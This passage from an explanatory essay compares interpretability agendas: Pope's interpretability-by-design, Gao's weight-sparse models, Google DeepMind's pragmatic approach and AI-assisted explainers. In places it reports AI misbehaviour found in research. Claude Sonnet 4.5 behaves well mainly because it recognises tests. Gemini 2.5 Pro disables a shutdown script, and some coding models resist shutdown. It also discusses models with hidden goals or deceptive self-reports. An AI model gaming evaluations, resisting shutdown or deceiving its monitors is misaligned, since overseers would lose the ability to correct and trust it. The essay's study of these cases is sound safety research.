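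Pope also wanted independent measures as a check, because a network might learn to score well on one measure without becoming easier to understand. For example, it could make each fact depend on a few neurons that the technique finds easily, and leave the rest of its computation as hard to follow as before. Something similar happened in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues tried a new activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. More neurons came to respond to a single concept, but Barez and colleagues explain that the network represented other concepts with weak activations, which a later step amplified. In the related case of Drori's misleading circuits, a search for small circuits found some that the model was not using.

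A more basic problem with suppressability is that it measures changes in probability, which may not change the model's answer. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same technique to grammar and found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Suppressing them shifted the probabilities but reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. The average effect on facts may be just as misleading. If a model gives "Dublin" a probability of 60 per cent, reducing it by 29 per cent leaves about 43 per cent, which may still be more than any other word gets. In tests of factual editing that the paper cites, the technique produced the intended answer between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the facts.

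The neurons also did not correspond neatly to grammar. Suppressing the plural neuron made the model less likely to produce "scattered", which is not plural but tends to appear before plural nouns. A stronger editing method, which changes weights instead of activations, succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time on the sentences it targeted, but the changes did not carry over to related ones. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, a model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store patterns of wording rather than knowledge. A useful version of Pope's measure would have to count how often the answer changes and check that it changes consistently across different ways of asking.

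### The cost in performance

Pope expected "a lot of room to improve interpretability with minimal performance loss". He seems to have been right about modest improvements. Developers can train networks without dropout. Barez and colleagues also describe a way to retrain an existing language model so that each part of its attention layers uses information from only a few words. The retrained model performs almost as well as before, and diagrams of how it reaches an answer have fewer parts.

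Weight sparsity produced the clearest circuits, but among Gao and colleagues' models of the same total size, those with more zero weights were worse at predicting code. A larger model can make up for this, but a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability, both in training and in use. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore get a much weaker model by making it sparse.

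Part of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits designed for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A table with a few nonzero weights scattered through it can't make good use of the faster circuits. Training also computes updates for all the weights that are set to zero. Gao and colleagues think they can reduce the waste considerably, but not eliminate it. Even a chip built for sparse networks would need extra space for wiring that can connect any weight to any part of the calculation, so it could never be as efficient as dense hardware. They expect that sparse models of this kind will probably never be as capable as the leading models.

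In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao called the method's expense a "terrible cost". He also described having to train special models as a drawback, which he accepted because it makes the circuits so clean. He didn't regard the method mainly as a way to build better models. The team hopes to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the same patterns in ordinary networks.

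They have also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. In one trial, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A second trial, with a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

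## How the post compares with the ambitious and pragmatic camps

Pope hoped for both better understanding and better control of networks, and saw no need to rank the two. By the end of 2025, researchers were arguing about which to pursue. The ambitious camp wants a complete, tested understanding of how networks work. The pragmatic camp picks measurable safety problems and uses the simplest method that solves them.

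### The pragmatic case

Neel Nanda and his colleagues used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which they published in December 2025, explains why they gave up that goal. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress, and several obstacles persisted. When researchers ablate one part of a network, for example, other parts often compensate, which hides what the first part was doing. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is far more computation to explain. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth studying directly, such as noticing when someone is testing them.

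The team blames some of its slow progress on poor feedback. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations from a small number of concepts. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough or what a better one would let people do. The team learned more by using the tools. It had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The tools were more useful for finding things that nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a particular person or place.

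The team's remedy is the proxy task, a measurable test on today's models that stands in for a problem with future ones. A researcher first chooses a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. The proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in one current model. It is a good proxy if success would convince the researcher that they had made progress towards the larger goal. Some proxy tasks test how well researchers understand a model. In one, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged other teams to find it. For any proxy task, Google DeepMind recommends trying prompting, steering, probes and the model's own written reasoning before inventing a new method.

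The team's main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested, then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals.

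The subtracted pattern might also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case removing it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts it happened. The project also didn't begin with a proxy task. Lindsey's group started by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks more helpful for checking a discovery than for making one. The example therefore supports simple methods and partial understanding better than it supports the team's advice on planning research.

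One commenter objected to that advice more generally, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world and would have fared badly if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Members of Nanda's team disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. The team wants some to continue, but expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it.

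### The ambitious case

Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI built the weight-sparse models, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He spoke for himself, not for OpenAI.

Gao compares fully understanding a model to using a debugger. A programmer can look for a mistake by making a program print messages as it runs, but each message reveals little, and together they may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the running program directly, and often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects full understanding to help most with questions that can't be answered from a model's outward behaviour, such as whether it is scheming against its developers.

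Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a software fix works has a better idea of which changes would break it than someone who changed settings until the software worked. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely stop working at some point, and that their users are just hoping the methods last long enough.

He also rejects the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback, and gives two kinds of test:

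- To test an explanation of when a neuron or other feature is active, researchers predict its activations from the explanation, put the predictions into the model in place of the real values, and check whether the model performs as well as before.
- To test a circuit, they use a method such as causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

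Gao admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests. He proposes starting with weaker versions and tightening them as methods improve. This weakens the incentive to pursue harder tests, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier test. Gao therefore argues that the field should give more credit for rigour.

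As evidence of progress, Gao compares the sparse models with a circuit that researchers described in 2022. That circuit used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to perform one simple language task, and the description left out the feed-forward layers. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be interpretable while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. He also concedes that neurons chosen at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

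The main reply in the comments was that no person can fully understand an AI system, because these systems absorb much of the world's detail and no human can hold all of it. Looking things up one question at a time doesn't help, because a perfect answer would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the system that might invalidate it. Gao could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, but the commenter then saw little reason to call the work ambitious. The commenter objected more to the stated goal than to the research. They liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of them more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different future systems.

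### Working from the top down, or handing the job to AI

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had already rejected the ambitious goal in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour depends on countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could explain what those weights do, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

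The argument about size counts against a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, since nobody expects the 12 nodes that close a quotation to replace the whole model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor record. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but it responded to something else on a different set of texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding which parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, were involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model's decision. This example is less relevant because Barez and colleagues class saliency maps separately from mechanistic methods.

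Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to make models more honest or harder to manipulate. In practice this is close to pragmatic interpretability. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 also acted on a broad pattern and didn't involve tracing a circuit.

A fourth position is to train an AI system to do the interpreting. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025), an essay by one of the researchers behind Predictive Concept Decoders, presents this as combining the strengths of both camps. In that system, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder predicts the model's behavior from that list alone. The researchers train both on a large amount of web text, then train the decoder to answer questions about the model. People can inspect the list to see what an answer was based on.

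The hope is that an assistant with enough data and computing power would understand the whole model and give people only the answers they need. This avoids the objection that no human can hold all the detail, but people would have to judge whether the assistant is right. Accurate prediction is also limited evidence of understanding, because an assistant, like a probe, may rely on signals that accompany the cause of a behaviour rather than on the cause itself.

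Several groups have since developed systems that turn activations into plain language. Barez and colleagues describe explainers trained on another model's internal activity, often starting from a copy of that model. In a related approach, researchers train a model to report on itself. Such reports can be fluent but wrong. They may change when someone rephrases the question, and a misaligned model might produce deceptive reports. Barez and colleagues recommend checking the reports by experiment. For example, if a model reports that a concept led to its answer, ablating that concept should change the answer.

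### Where Pope fits

Pope's definition of interpretability would cover the work of both camps, including the steering of Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind uses the word more narrowly. It says the Sonnet project involved work with a model's internals but was not interpretability, because the aim was control.

Pope's main proposal is closest to Gao's research. Pope and Gao both want to change how people train networks and to have a measure of interpretability that researchers can steadily improve. Besides suppressability, Pope suggested penalising correlations between neurons' activations, hoping that a network would form small, sparsely connected circuits. He warned that the neurons might instead develop more complicated relationships that the penalty would miss. Gao similarly expects researchers to discover flaws in their measures and replace them.

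Pope wanted interpretable models for practical use, while Gao's sparse models are research tools. Google DeepMind was discouraging about Pope's version of the idea. It saw some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable systems.

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations, including the pragmatic and the ambitious. They write that interpretability by design blurs the boundary between those two, because it makes a practical change to a model in pursuit of full understanding. They suggest that in the short term it may be a separate "engineering" orientation, which treats interpretability as something to optimise. The engineering orientation describes Pope's proposals better than either camp does. His evidence from neuroscience, however, fits the top-down approach of Hendrycks and Hiscott,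 because Olds and Milner didn't need to trace a circuit.

Pope's later arguments for optimism about AI have little to do with interpretability. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) puts the chance of catastrophe at about 5 per cent and responds to Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who considers it nearly certain that AI will end humanity. Most of Pope's arguments are about how training shapes a model's values and why human evolution is a poor guide to the result. When Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could align AI built from "giant inscrutable matrices", Pope replied that the problem under discussion had a simple explanation in terms of rewards, and that the lesson was not to reward AIs for bad actions. He did not argue that researchers could make the matrices easier to read. In a footnote, he did cite the internal structure of networks as one reason to doubt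 that training would produce a hidden agent that manipulates its own training.

Later that year, Pope and Nora Belrose published "AI Is Easy to Control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, according to Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). They called AIs "white boxes", by which Pope meant that an algorithm with access to a network's internals can control it better than one without, even if the person running it doesn't know how the network works. In a reply to Byrnes, Belrose also based the argument on optimisation by such algorithms. When a critic read "white boxes" as a claim about interpretability, Pope answered that it had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability. In another essay, he listed direct changes to a model's internal states as one way to control AI, alongside prompting and training.

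In the comments on his 2021 essay, Pope promised two more posts. One would explore radical methods, such as passing an AI's concepts directly to a human brain. The other would argue that, for deep theoretical reasons, systems that are easy to train also tend to be interpretable. Neither is among the posts he published on LessWrong between March 2023 and February 2024, which are mostly about evolution, training and arguments for AI doom.

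### What the camps disagree about

Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind thinks that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy special cases. Nanda's team believes that researchers can achieve a lot with the clear part. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. The team didn't need to look inside the network to investigate this. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation may not hold for every model, because another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

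Partial understanding is less reliable when a model has learned to hide something, so current methods are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that correcting a model whenever an internal warning sign appears also encourages it to misbehave without showing the sign. The commenter expected a full explanation to be harder to evade, but nobody has one to test. Barez and colleagues say that a model's plain-language account of itself can suggest what to investigate but can't establish that the model has no hidden goal.

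The camps also disagree about whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones. Google DeepMind holds projects on toy models, or on language models as small as GPT-2 Small, to a higher standard because they may only reveal quirks of those models. Gao hopes to build a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and use what his team learns to build an interpretable GPT-2. Some ideas do carry over, such as superposition, which was first clearly demonstrated in tiny networks and which Nanda's team says has stayed relevant for years and across different architectures. Detailed explanations have generalized less well, even within a single model in the Chinchilla study. Gao's team provided more direct evidence that findings can transfer when it edited a dense model through a sparse one, though the results were mixed.

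Even the first step of Gao's plan is a long way off, since most weights in the best sparse model still have no reliable explanation. The delay matters because Google DeepMind wants its work to produce results within about ten years and prioritizes the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. Amodei, who is much more hopeful about fully explaining how models work, also warned that AI was advancing faster than interpretability. A supporter of Gao's position replied that there may be more than a few years left and that AI systems could do much of the research. Language models already do some of it. In the standard procedure that Barez and colleagues describe, one model proposes an explanation for a feature, and another uses the explanation to predict when the feature will be active on new text.

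Pope's approach requires developers to choose an interpretable design before training begins, whereas researchers can add a probe or a steering pattern to a finished model.
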